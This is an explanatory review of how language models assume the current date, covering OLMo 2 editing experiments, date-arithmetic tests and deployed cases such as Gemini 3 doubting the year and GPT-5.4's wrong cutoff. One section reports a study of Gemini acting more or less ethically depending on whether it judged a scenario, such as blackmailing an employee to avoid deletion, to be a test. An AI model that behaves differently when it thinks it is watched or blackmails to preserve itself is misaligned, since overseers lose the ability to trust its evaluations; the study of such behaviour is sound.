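| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
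| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed its target, either the year the model gives when asked directly or the year implied by its verb tense, and left the other near 2022. The edited models can give 1988 as the current year while using the past tense for 2020, or give 2023 while using the past tense for 2040.

Shifted examples had more effect than the researchers' summary suggests, but they moved the associative year only towards the future, to 2029, 2040 and 2050. The researchers count an associative year within three years of the target as a partial success, which includes the result for 2017. That result doesn't show any movement, because the associative year was 2020 for every target before 2020. A possible reason for the difference is that the shifted examples put years like 2035 in the past tense, and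 the pretraining text contained little about those years. Moving the associative year back to 2005 would require overcoming many sentences that put 2010 in the past tense.

Zhao and colleagues updated Llama 2's default answers and suggested that further training might align a model's "internal sense of time". The OLMo 2 results weaken the idea that a model has a single such sense. A method that updates a model's facts might not change its answer about the current year or its verb tenses. Neither study measured all three in the same model.

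### A habit of language or an assumed date?

A model may prefer "was" after "1960" for reasons unrelated to the current date. Most sentences about 1960 use the past tense, so a model can learn the combination without comparing 1960 with any other date. The researchers' word counts also have associative years, even though they contain no assumption about the current date.

Their attempt to measure the tense year without numbers also supports this objection. They gave the OLMo 2 models 29 openings about named events, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, after the end of the training data, so a model that compared their date with the present should have used the future tense. The models mostly used the past tense for all the events, and post-training strengthened this preference. However, small models may not have known when the later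 events would happen, and "During the" often begins an account of a past event.

In five early layers, the internal quantity that controls tense seems to reflect the size of a number, not time specifically. The researchers could copy it from a sum, such as "16 * 1850 + 1953 is", and get the expected tense more than 90% of the time. Copying from sums stopped working in later layers, so the quantity may become specific to dates there.

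But the model must have learned more than separate pairs of years and verbs, because the copying experiment used years from 1000 to 4000, and hardly any text discusses the year 3127. OLMo 2 7B seems to apply a general rule that numbers above a certain point take the future tense. It is still unclear whether anything besides the choice of verb depends on that point.

If the tense reflects a belief about the present, the model should assume the same year in many contexts besides verb choice. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) propose three tests of how deeply a model believes a fact that researchers have implanted: whether it uses the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as true statements. For example, after implanting the false claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, they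 checked whether the model used that temperature when writing software for an oven.

Weight edits did poorly on these tests, often changing one aspect of a fact without the rest. The edits of the current year seem to have the same problem. Prompts did affect indirectly related tasks, but the model often gave up the implanted fact under pressure. Training on about 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact worked best, but van Adrichem and colleagues did not try this method on the current year. Training on articles, letters and manuals written as though in 2041 might change both the stated year and the verb tenses.

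Slocum and colleagues also found a direct conflict between new knowledge and a stated cutoff. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented events dated after its cutoff. When asked about those events, the model still declined to answer 20% of the time on the grounds that they fell after its knowledge cutoff, down from 50% before the training.

### Tests that would separate the two

Date arithmetic could show whether tense reflects an assumed date. The edited versions of OLMo 2 would be useful here, because their two years are far apart. One has an associative year of 2041 and a declarative year of 2023. A tester could ask it, without supplying a date, how old someone born in 1990 is, and calculate:

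implied current year = birth year + stated age

An answer of about 51 would match the associative year, and an answer of about 33 would match the declarative year. The objection that tense is only a habit would be much weaker if the ages matched the associative year across many such questions, and stronger if they matched the declarative year. Scattered answers would suggest that the model has no single assumed year. The tester should ask for the number alone, because a model that first writes out the current year would be using its stated year. A version of the test about planning could ask whether someone whose lease ends in 2030 should start looking for a new flat.

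The answers would also have to move to the predicted value, since changing a date can affect a model's answers even when the date is irrelevant. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) set the date in nine models' system prompts to each day of 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions unrelated to time differed by up to six percentage points between the best and worst days. No date was consistently better, and rewording the system prompt had about as large an effect in the model they used for comparison.

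Published tests cover parts of this design. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024), two models named 2021 as the current year, so the test questions were written relative to 2021, with "4 years ago" meaning 2017. The models did up to 35% worse on these questions than on questions that named the year. This suggests that they didn't reliably calculate from the year they had named, though the extra subtraction could also have caused mistakes. Repeating the questions with other starting years would show which year best fits the answers.

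A forum post, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, reports informal tests in which models didn't seem to assume any particular current date. With no system prompt, GPT-4.1 answered yes to the title question and to whether any mammoths were still alive in December. A person would normally take "December" to mean the most recent one. But the questions resembled an exam and demanded one-word answers, so the model may have been guessing which year an examiner had in mind. In other tasks, a model does assume a particular year. In *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025), a user complains that a coding assistant kept adding "2024" to its web searches in 2025.

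A third way of estimating the year a model treats as the present gives different results. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate how similar pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 are. They reasoned that a model, like a person, should distinguish neighbouring years most sharply around its own present. Five models had a fairly clear point of sharpest distinction: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Llama's point is more than a decade before its reported cutoff. The researchers warn that other features of the numbers affect these estimates, so the early dates may have little to do with time.

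*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant planning test so far. It tests whether models act on a date they have just acknowledged. Because the models have access to the true date, the test can't show which year they assume without one. In one scenario, a user has booked a medical check-up for 6 May and saved notes on how to prepare. On 5 June the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The researchers examined 346 answers to questions like this from four models that show their reasoning. In 342 cases, the reasoning noted that the appointment had passed, but in 116 of those the final answer still treated it as upcoming.

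Poor date arithmetic can't explain this, because the same four models each got at least 69 out of 70 simple date questions right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B accounted for 111 of the 116 cases, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for none. Some answers repeated, almost word for word, an earlier plan in the saved notes to rest "tonight" and continue preparing the next day. No model made the mistake when Su and colleagues added a note stating that the appointment date had passed.

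## Reports of deployed models with the wrong date

Users tend to discover that a model has assumed the wrong date when they mention something recent and it treats this as a mistake or a trick. The best-known case involves Google's Gemini 3. On 17 November 2025, the day before its release, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model kept dismissing his proof and suggested that he was deliberately misleading it.

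Karpathy had left the model's search tool off by mistake. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that once he turned it on, Gemini 3 used it to find the date and apologised. Its response included the line "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now," according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report.

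The year 2024 is roughly what we would expect from a model that treats the end of its training data as the present. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the model was almost ten months out of date at release. At first, it gave the year as 2024 and argued on that basis, so its statements and assumptions were consistent.

Some suspicion was reasonable because, with search off, all the evidence came from Karpathy, and a user can invent a news story. But the model was wrong to treat a hoax as more likely than a date ten months after its training data ended, since developers normally release models months after their cutoffs.

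The news accounts are all based on one post by Karpathy on X, so they describe a single case. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions that other users replied with similar stories, but people whose models accepted the date had little reason to reply.

### Earlier reports about Gemini 2.5

Gemini 2.5 had the same problem seven months earlier. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, describes a user working on a script whose output contained 2025 dates. In its written reasoning, the model attributed these dates to a faulty system clock. When the user wrote that it was 3 April 2025, the model cited an "internal clock" in its reasoning and listed a typo as the most likely explanation. It then answered that it was 3 April 2024.

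Another user pointed out that language models have no internal clock. The day and month the model gave match the ones the user had just given, so the model probably supplied only the year. A third user convinced Gemini that the user was writing from 2025, but Gemini still placed itself in April 2024 and treated the user as a visitor from the future.

A second thread, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (2025), shows a real conflict between a stated and an assumed date. Asked to review a long document, Gemini 2.5 correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025. It then objected that the document referred to future events, citing fires in January 2025 and an article published that March. The OLMo 2 models show a similar mismatch between the year they state and the verb tense they use. However, Gemini may simply have compared the dates badly, and we can't tell from one review whether it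 did.

The software around a model also affects whether it gives the right date. Users in the first thread found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date on Gemini's website and the wrong year in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One of them explained that the website gives the model search and other tools, while AI Studio gives it none by default. Another objected that the model had given the right date in AI Studio a few days before. If so, the change probably came from the service and not from the model's weights.

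In May 2025, AI-written answers on Google's search page similarly stated that it was not 2025. Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) marked the problem as fixed on 30 May. A company can fix such an error by adding the date to a prompt, which does not change the model's default year.

The errors can waste a lot of time. One user in the AI Studio thread described asking for help with a Windows network problem. The model repeatedly attributed the problem to a wrong date on the user's system, and the user looked for the fault before realising that the model's date was wrong.

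### Correct answers and reasoning that treats them as fiction

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro could use search and still treat what it found as invented. jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, asked it about current affairs and quoted from the reasoning displayed alongside the answers:

| Question | How the reasoning treated the evidence |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | News from 2026 looked like "alternate reality or satire" |
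| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were speculative models from hypothetical scenarios |
| Did the US vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | The search results were "almost certainly simulated", and the question was probably a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The user might want predictions or fiction, or the system clock might be wrong |

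The final answers were nearly always reasonable. For the first question, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. The main drawback jefftk describes is the time and text the model uses to build an elaborate hypothetical before it answers.

Gemini 3 adopts the true date in its answer but not in its reasoning. For the question about the vice president, it planned to present the search results as "current reality" and to add a disclaimer only if necessary, in effect playing the part of an assistant in 2026. This is the reverse of most of the experiments with declared dates, where models complied in their wording but their answers still drew on later knowledge.

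A tester who read only the answers would conclude that Gemini 3 had accepted the date. A correct statement about the present is therefore weak evidence of the date a model assumes, particularly when the prompt or a search supplies the information. The assumed date could still affect an answer when the search finds little. For the question about surprising events, the reasoning included a plan to write a forecast "framed as 'current news'", so a user who asked for facts could get predictions instead.

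Google shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, so a striking phrase in the quoted reasoning may come from the summary rather than the original text. Written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces the answer. Four questions are too few to estimate how often the problem occurs, but they are still some evidence, because the question about the Department of War was the first that jefftk thought of trying for the post.

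### Speculative text about the future

Gemini's training data mentions 2026 almost only in forecasts, plans and fiction, so the model may continue a prompt set in 2026 as it would continue a hypothetical. This would explain the disbelief without requiring Gemini to hold any firm belief about the date. If this explanation is correct, the disbelief should appear only when a prompt contains a recent date or recent events.

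A simple calculation shows why more evidence may not help. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence | date is real) / *P*(evidence | date is invented)

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a date in 2026 is real, and each news article is twice as likely to appear if the date is real as if it is invented. Seven independent articles multiply the odds by 2⁷, or 128, which makes the date slightly more likely real than invented. But if the model assumes that a simulation would contain equally convincing articles, no number of them will change the odds.

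In its reasoning about the vice president, Gemini even counted the correct date as evidence of a test. Its prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, which should have settled the matter. The numbers above only illustrate a possible reason why Karpathy's articles failed to convince the model when its own search succeeded, and nothing shows that Gemini computes anything like these odds. A search result is harder to attribute to a user, although by February the model was explaining away search results too.

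### Doubt learned from another model's answers

Speculative text can't be the whole explanation, according to experiments by Google's own researchers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, measures "date confusion" with 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents dated 2026. A second model then judges whether the first expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that it really is 2026.

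To find out which stage of training produces the doubt, the researchers gave the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the step in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Every run used the same 10,000 prompts from the training set of OLMo 3, an open model that doesn't show the problem, and only the responses differed. One run used the responses already in OLMo's training set, which two other models had written. The other runs used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

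Date confusion persisted when Gemini 3 Flash was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses but not when it was trained on OLMo's. In the runs with a single teacher, the student's score broadly followed the teacher's, though the student always expressed less doubt. All of these students had the same pretraining, including the same speculative text about 2026. That text may make the doubt possible, but post-training examples largely determine whether a model expresses it.

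The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, either Gemini's response or OLMo's mentioned a date. They replaced or dropped only these and left the rest alone:

| Treatment of the 734 prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | OLMo's | Present |
| OLMo's responses | Gemini's | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

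Replacing about 7% of the responses removed the behaviour, while deleting the same examples had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that the model still doubts the date after the deletion because such doubt is consistent with the rest of Gemini's responses. Developers who find examples of a model doubting the date would therefore do better to rewrite them than to delete them.

This differs from the result for OLMo 2, where removing every example that contained a year changed the year the model stated. The two experiments measured different things, since a model can state the right year and still express doubt about it. But both indicate that post-training strongly influences how a model treats the present.

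The test counts only written doubt. Training on another model's responses changes how a student writes its reasoning, so some students may have kept the old assumption but stopped mentioning it. A test of date arithmetic without a stated date would help check this. The rates also come from documents chosen to provoke the problem, so they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary conversations.

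Reinforcement learning, a later part of post-training, doesn't seem to be necessary for date confusion, since Gemini 3 Flash already showed it after supervised fine-tuning alone. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by the same Google DeepMind team, compared fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with the released models and found similar results across a range of safety tests.

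### When a model takes a situation for a test

Mistaking the present for fiction could affect more than how a model handles dates. An earlier post by the team at Google DeepMind examined how Gemini interprets invented scenarios, such as one where an AI system can avoid deletion by blackmailing an employee. A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning, not just summaries, and recorded what kind of situation Gemini took itself to be in.

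Gemini took fewer unethical actions than it did overall when it identified a trap or a safety test in its reasoning, and more when it identified a puzzle or a simulation. The researchers give no rate for doubts about the date, and they note that their results don't show that the interpretation caused the behaviour.

Those scenarios were invented, so Gemini's suspicion was correct. But Gemini may also classify a real request from a user in 2026 as a simulation because of its date. If that classification affects behaviour, the model might handle a real task with less care. This is conjecture, because none of these studies varied the date and measured the effect on Gemini's behaviour.

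### GPT-5.4's instructions give the wrong cutoff

A model can also report a wrong date because its developer supplied one. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff and declined to state later facts as reliable. When asked, the model answered that the date was in its system prompt. dmarkin traced it to the system prompt that OpenAI adds to every API request, separate from anything the customer writes.

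OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page lists a cutoff of 31 August 2025, fourteen months later than the date the model gave. Another user in the thread got the model to recall news from as late as June 2025 without web search. A third person reproduced the wrong answer, noted that it conflicted with the documentation and promised to raise it with the team.

In this case, GPT-5.4 accurately reported the cutoff in its system prompt, but that date was wrong and contradicted OpenAI's own documentation. The model had no better source for its cutoff, and a model that ignored its system prompt would cause other problems. The date may have been left over from an older model's prompt, though nobody in the thread confirmed this.

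The error also affects answers to questions that aren't about the cutoff. According to dmarkin, the same prompt supplies the current date. In March 2026, it would therefore have implied that GPT-5.4 had no knowledge of the previous 21 months, although the model's training data covered all but about six of them. The refusals resemble GPT-4o's denial of the meeting between Biden and Xi, which stopped once the system prompt gave a later cutoff. The same change could be tested on GPT-5.4 by adding the documented cutoff to the customer's part of the prompt and counting the remaining refusals.

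The evidence about the prompt is indirect because it comes from the model's own description, and models sometimes invent such text. The claim about news from June 2025 rests on one user's remark, which didn't include the questions or answers. Still, a second person got the same wrong cutoff, and the documented date is easy to check. Any study that asks models for their cutoffs through an API could likewise mistake a line from a prompt for the model's own estimate.

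### Reports from 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed date confusion in the DeepMind experiments of June 2026. A later version of Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists the same January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer models had a longer gap between cutoff and release.

The forum post *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints* describes an error in a task unrelated to dates. A developer used the model to clean up speech transcripts by removing filler words and correcting punctuation, but it also changed "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3". It apparently treated names newer than the ones it knew as transcription errors. This kind of mistake is harder to notice than an argument about the year because the output looks like a clean transcript.

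In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool accepted an offer to add supporting links to a website. None of the links worked, and the model's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. The same user got several good, current links from Gemini's website. The user suspected that Google trains the coding model differently, but access to search could also explain the difference.

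The problem also appeared in other companies' products. rdoghi (2026) filed the bug report *The Gemini model is unable to compare the current Date* against a test version of Firefox from 12 March 2026, after asking the browser's built-in assistant for tips on a video game. Such reports show that a fault occurred in a particular version, but not how often, because people don't usually file a report when the date is right.

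None of these reports covers Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Of the two main faults, a wrong cutoff in a system prompt may be easier to fix than disbelief in the date. OpenAI can correct the cutoff by editing one line, without retraining. But if Google trains a new Gemini on responses from an older one, the DeepMind results suggest that the new model could inherit the disbelief even with a later cutoff.
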